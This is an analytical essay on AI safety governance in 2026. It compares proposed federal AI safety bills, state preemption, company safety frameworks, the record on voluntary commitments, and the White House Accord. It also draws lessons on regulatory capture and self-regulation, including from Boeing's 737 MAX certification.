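Opponents of an override worry that it would freeze the rules. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against it, and he said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The concern is reasonable, given how quickly S.B. 53's definition of an incident became inadequate. Congress could reduce the problem by letting an agency update the federal duties, but states would then depend on that agency to do so.

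Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, suggested at the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave any remaining clashes to ordinary conflict preemption. Companies would get much of the consistency they want, because states would have less reason to legislate.

### Three federal proposals

Three proposals for a federal safety law were under discussion at the start of December 2026, and none had become law.

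| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | Frontier models; the sponsors' announcement gives no threshold |
| Outside evaluation | Regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Yearly audits for large developers; continuing assessment for the largest | Outside checks, not described in detail |
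| Power to stop a model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Secretary of Commerce, with later court review | Emergency authority against serious and immediate dangers |
| Effect on state law | Overrides some state laws | July version: override; November revision: floor | Floor |
| Status | Private draft | July version introduced; revised text not yet published | Outline published 19 November; not introduced |

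The coverage figures for Anthropic's draft come from the company's June policy proposal, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Details of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by revenue and AI development spending. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The very large tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The Act therefore covers a well-funded company with few customers, which would escape California's heavier duties. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers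 learned to build dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The bill also separates two kinds of outside check. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they comply with their frameworks, which would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. This addresses the main objection to S.B. 53, that a developer can pass an audit against a weak framework. But the bill treats safeguards as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who was optimistic about the benefits could accept a great deal of risk.

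Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Both bills would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger of the kind the bill covers.

The proposals differ more on who could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to convince a judge first, which would protect developers better against a mistaken order but leave a dangerous model running longer.

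Anthropic's draft would also forbid every other federal agency to suspend a model. The company has an obvious interest in such limits after the export order it faced in June, although published accounts do not make clear whether the draft would restrict orders of that kind. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

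The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, although the word "new" could suggest that older laws would survive. Generally applicable laws would remain, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since the clause does not list that subject.

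Trahan changed the override to a floor on 19 November. Her revision also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Politico (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Beyer says they are still seeking advice on the text.

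Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will have to start again. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Republican co-sponsors therefore matter, and a floor that attracts Democrats may cause the FRONTIER Act to lose its most important one.

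The July version would also put most of this work under the Commerce Department, which already licenses chips through BIS. Commerce would gain the power to raise the compute threshold, set the minimum content of safety frameworks and license the verifiers. Officials could then coordinate the rules, which nobody can do now, but one administration could also loosen all of them at once.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

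Laws also change how companies write their own norms. Anthropic now has two main safety documents, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework written for regulators. Zhu dates the framework's first version to December 2025, just before California's S.B. 53 took effect. There, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, in almost the same words as the California law.

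Anthropic keeps its broader aims in the voluntary policy and its roadmap. S.B. 53 gives companies a reason to divide their promises this way. California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its statutory framework, so the developer's lawyers will want to limit that document to what the law requires and what the company is sure it can do. A company that misses a goal in a voluntary document mainly risks its reputation. OpenAI divides its documents in a similar way.

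Putting legally binding commitments in a separate compliance document has some advantages. If every published goal were binding, a cautious company might publish only easy ones. A separate document also gives regulators a text that doesn't change when the company rethinks its wider strategy. But the best-known promises may be the least enforceable. Someone who reads only the Responsible Scaling Policy could easily think that California can penalise Anthropic for breaking any part of it.

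Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause about two months after the first version of the compliance document. Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, so the timing does not show that S.B. 53 caused it.

Companies also influence lawmakers. In 2025, Anthropic published a transparency proposal for legislators. CSIS compared it with eight other texts and was surprised that only this proposal lacked measures to protect model weights, which S.B. 53 requires frameworks to address. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill borrows language from California's recent laws, according to Baker Botts. A practice can therefore start in a company's policy, become a state requirement, and then be proposed to Congress in a bill the company helped write.

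The July version of the FRONTIER Act would partly remove this circularity, because a federal official would set the minimum content of the document that companies must follow. Developers could still keep their more ambitious aims in a separate, non-binding policy.

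## Arguments for and against letting developers write safety norms

AI developers came to write most safety norms without anyone formally deciding that they should. They published their norms first, and legislatures built on them. Defenders and critics of this arrangement mostly agree on how it works, but they disagree about how developers behave when nobody can overrule them and about who is entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear.

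### The case for

Defenders of developer-written norms argue first that developers know their models best. A developer watches its model during training, sees how it fails in tests and learns how customers misuse it, usually long before any official does. A legislator without that information could easily require a test that is pointless for newer models.

But governments know things that developers don't. OpenAI conceded in a June 2026 proposal for a federal law that no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction (annotated in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Developers also have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, even if their engineers may be able to estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon.

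Developers can also revise their norms quickly. OpenAI tightened its monitoring about a month after the Hugging Face attack, and no legislature acted that fast. But speed is an advantage only if the revisions improve the norms. Zhu found that when developers materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it three times out of four.

Developers write different frameworks, so they are in effect testing different approaches to safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, count this among the advantages of voluntary measures, which also let companies aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. Stelling and colleagues add that once one developer adopts a measure, it is harder for others to call it impractical.

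The experiment shows what companies are able to do, but not whether what they do prevents catastrophes, because there are too few catastrophes to compare. It also can't reveal a weakness that all the frameworks share. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks, and most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. The researchers could see this only because they used criteria from other industries.

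Finally, defenders expect reputational pressure to partly substitute for law. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when a bad rating could hurt hiring or relations with regulators. But a company's reputation suffers only for conduct that people notice, and outsiders see little of how a company protects its model weights or tests unreleased models.

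### The case against

A developer pays the full cost of a safeguard but would bear only part of the harm from not having it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $200 million and removes a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. Society gains an expected $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth its cost. But if the company is worth $10 billion, its owners cannot lose more than that. The safeguard saves them an expected $100 million, which is less than it costs, so they would do better financially to skip it.

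Defenders can reply that the most valuable developers have far more than $10 billion to lose, and that after a serious accident they would lose customers and perhaps their freedom to operate. This narrows the gap for the leading companies, but the argument is weaker for smaller competitors and for catastrophes whose damage would exceed any company's value.

Critics also expect competition to weaken private norms. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of several kinds of AI governance, a lab that weakens its safety standards gives the others a market incentive to do the same. Anthropic cited similar pressure when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The best reply is that competition weakens public rules too. France and Germany pressed the EU to raise its compute threshold partly to ease the burden on local firms, so moving a norm from a company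 to a government may not remove the pressure to weaken it.

The public has no vote on a safety framework, although it would suffer most of the harm if one failed. Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, said in December 2026 that AI companies can no longer act as if they decide what happens, according to a BBC report relayed by Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*.

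Defenders answer that voters have an indirect say, because a legislature can replace a company's norm at any time, and voters can hold it responsible if it leaves the details to developers. This assumes legislators know what they are leaving to developers, which is doubtful when companies' own accounts don't fully identify most of the changes they make.

Early private norms also shape later law, because legislators copy what already exists. Khan notes that published frameworks and state disclosure rules already give Congress a template for transparency duties, but there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. Congress is therefore likely to require transparency first, even if it is not the most important issue. OpenAI's proposal limits "safety" to catastrophic risks, which leaves out fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Khan calls this defensible but convenient, since it shifts much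 of the burden from developers to government.

Still, a legislature takes less risk by copying a practice that companies have tried than by inventing one, and it can go further later, as Illinois did when it required outside evaluation. The objection is strongest against a federal law that would stop states from going further.

### What happened to the 2023 White House commitments

Past pledges are the best test of whether companies keep their word. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

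Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They counted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

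A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices secret. High scores can also mislead. Eight companies did not make models that produce images or sound, so they met the commitment to label such content without doing much. Every company published what its models could do, but this also helps to sell the models. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the pledges had changed the companies' behaviour, because they had no evidence of what the companies would have done without them.

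Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 had published nothing that met any of the three indicators. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its other results, because the average would have been 20.8% even if the remaining five companies had all matched the top score of 66.7%.

Sharing information with the government was rarer still. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for it, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Companies therefore did best where disclosure did them little harm or attracted customers, roughly as one would expect if they complied mainly for the sake of their reputations.

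### What happened to the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because publishing a safety framework was one of the promises. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). According to the Journal of Cyber Policy, the Midas Project reported nine days after the deadline that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

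Eight of the twenty signatories had no full framework in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having failed to honour the commitment, including the three Chinese signatories as well as IBM and Samsung, which had made partial efforts. In March 2025, after the deadline had passed, METR listed seven companies as having published nothing. Only one of them, NVIDIA, had produced a framework by December.

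The pledge probably still had some effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, the year of the deadline. Some of those companies might have published one anyway, but a shared deadline made it easy for journalists and watchdogs to ask whether each company had done so.

Signatories also made a promise that was harder to keep than the one to publish. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic's later decision to drop its unconditional promise to pause is hard to reconcile with that promise. Other developers could satisfy it by raising their thresholds, which they set themselves. No published study appears to have tested whether companies kept this promise, and outsiders would struggle to do so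 because they rarely see decisions about unreleased models.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

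Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

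These promises would fill a gap, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on internal audit. But the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and it leaves the companies to work out standards and best practices among themselves. None of the four layers commits a company to hold back a dangerous model.

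The accord also provides no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company might break consumer protection law by falsely claiming to have hired an auditor, but not simply by failing to hire one.

The administration and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company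 that missed one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), uses the word "nonbinding", which fits the accord better. The deadlines are still useful because anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III launched ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), they came out of a meeting he hosted in September at Dumfries House in Scotland and confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran afterwards. Officials, academics and people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon took part.

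It is safer to say that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them than to call the companies signatories, as LaCasse does. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the document has no list of signatories, and Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that no company has formally signed.

The principles call for AI that serves people and the environment and is "safe, honest and transparent by design". They say that humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or liberty. They also call for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, attacks on critical systems and self-replicating AI. They provide for no reporting or enforcement, so a breach has no formal consequence. Most are also too general for anyone to prove that a company broke them.

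One of the principles the companies agreed to is that "technical power confers no right to govern." They thereby accepted, at least in words, the critics' point about legitimacy. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to take up the subject themselves and plans to seek a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

### Capture and the use of expertise

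Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss gave roughly this definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They argued that anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it and that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused the move. Meetings between officials and companies are not enough to prove capture, since regulators need to talk to developers to write good rules.

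California's S.B. 53 illustrates how much evidence is needed to tell whether lobbying shaped a law. Before passing the bill, lawmakers removed its yearly outside audits and cut its maximum penalty. Both changes favoured developers, and companies lobbied over the text. But legislators may have dropped the audits because they doubted there would be enough competent auditors. Companies' letters to legislators, the dates of the amendments and the advice of experts with no stake in the outcome could help show which explanation is right. If those experts had recommended the same cuts, lawmakers would appear to have relied on expertise in the ordinary way.

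A regulator is also less likely to be captured if it can check what the industry tells it and sometimes decides against the industry. The EU's AI Office decided against developers in July 2026, when it told them to limit their use of marginal-risk clauses. This is some evidence against capture, but one decision is not conclusive.

Comparing drafts doesn't show which ideas never reached a draft. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and thirteen named advocacy. OpenAI's narrow definition of "safety" could set the agenda, because if Congress adopted it, many harms would drop out of the debate without anyone voting to exclude them.

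### Why companies lobby, and why they ask for regulation

A company that calls for regulation may still try to weaken it. In 2022 OpenAI argued to EU officials that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. TIME obtained documents from this lobbying and published them in June 2023, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation. A company can consistently want some rules and oppose others, but the public heard mostly about OpenAI's support for regulation.

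In its June 2026 proposal, OpenAI argued on democratic grounds that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation, and that the world needs more than voluntary commitments. It also asked Congress to override state laws so that one set of rules applies. Under the proposal, CAISI, the government's testing centre, would evaluate each frontier model before release. But Khan points out that the centre could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. The centre would also develop its methods with the companies whose models it tests. Khan argues that public consultation on each change to the rules would help prevent those companies from capturing the process.

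Eight days later Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Anthropic usually argues that a careful developer needs a law to bind its competitors, and it has given the same reason for its draft bill. In September 2026, however, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safe deployment is each company's responsibility, not a matter for a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker. Days later he said that if labs could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down".

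The companies also disagree over elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes having AI laws that differ from state to state. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Developers want different rules, and one company may gain from a rule that its competitors oppose, so talk of capture by "the industry" can be too simple.

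Companies can also call for strict rules out of self-interest. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. OpenAI promises in its proposal to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups. Khan replies that nobody can judge this promise until the law specifies which companies must undergo audits and evaluations and who pays for them.

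### Sharing the work between companies and the state

Several arrangements use companies' knowledge without giving them the last word. Each requires the state to be good at something.

| Arrangement | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks day to day | What the state must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53 | The developer | The developer | Notice when conduct departs from the developer's text |
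| Enforced self-regulation | The company, with official approval | A compliance unit inside the company | Judge whether proposed rules are strict enough |
| Regulatory markets | Licensed private regulators | The same regulators | Measure outcomes and withdraw licences from lax regulators |
| US aircraft certification | The aviation authority | Largely the manufacturer's employees | Know which parts of a design need its own attention |

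In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out a model called enforced self-regulation, in which each company proposes rules for its own operations. The regulator approves the rules or sends them back. A company that refuses to propose adequate rules must follow standard ones that are harsher or less suited to it. A compliance unit inside the company enforces the approved rules, and breaking them is an offence. The regulator audits the unit's work, and the head of the unit must tell the regulator if managers overrule it.

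S.B. 53 has the last of these features but lacks the approval and the harsher alternative. If it had both, a developer could not escape a promise by changing "will not" to "may", because the regulator could reject the change.

The weak point is the approval. Officials would need enough expertise to see that a plausible-looking test is too easy, and they would have to keep up with developers that revise their frameworks several times a year. An overworked regulator might approve nearly everything, which would give weak rules an official endorsement they lack today. The compliance unit's staff would also depend on the company for their pay and careers.

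In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write the detailed requirements and compete to achieve the outcomes at lower cost. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the proposal comes partly from the industry it would regulate. California's law on independent verifiers adopts part of the idea but does not require developers to hire one.

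Competition between regulators can go wrong because developers have a reason to choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could switch agencies, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring results and withdrawing licences.

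That works better for frequent harms than for rare ones. Suppose the government allows each developer a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a lax regulator lets its ten clients run a risk of 1%. Over ten years, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

A regulator that allowed ten times the permitted risk would thus have a better than one-in-three chance of a clean record after a decade. The government would have to judge the regulator by its methods, which requires the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to supply. There may also be too few frontier developers to support several competing regulators. Khan counts roughly five and suggests that, with so few, the government could assess them faster and more independently itself.

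### What happened when Boeing checked its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on aircraft. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, a unit of Boeing employees approved many design details on the FAA's behalf. The FAA set the standards and could take back any of the work.

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing later made it much more powerful, and it could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

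The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in September 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much work to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS. Its report cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who did the delegated work reported undue pressure. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

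An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system of delegated certification was effective and that the government should improve it rather than abandon it. US airlines went nearly 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, while manufacturers did much of the certification work. Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and made it unlawful for managers to interfere with them.

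Current AI rules compare unfavourably with aviation rules in one respect, because under S.B. 53 a developer writes the safety standard and does most of the checking, whereas Boeing's staff checked designs against standards the government had written. Aviation regulators also had decades of accident investigations to learn from. They could ground the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, but nobody can withdraw an AI model once copies of its weights are public.

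The FAA could also take back the work it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft and had its own inspectors issue them. It began to return part of that task to Boeing only in September 2025. An AI regulator could do the same only if it employed people able to take over the tests.
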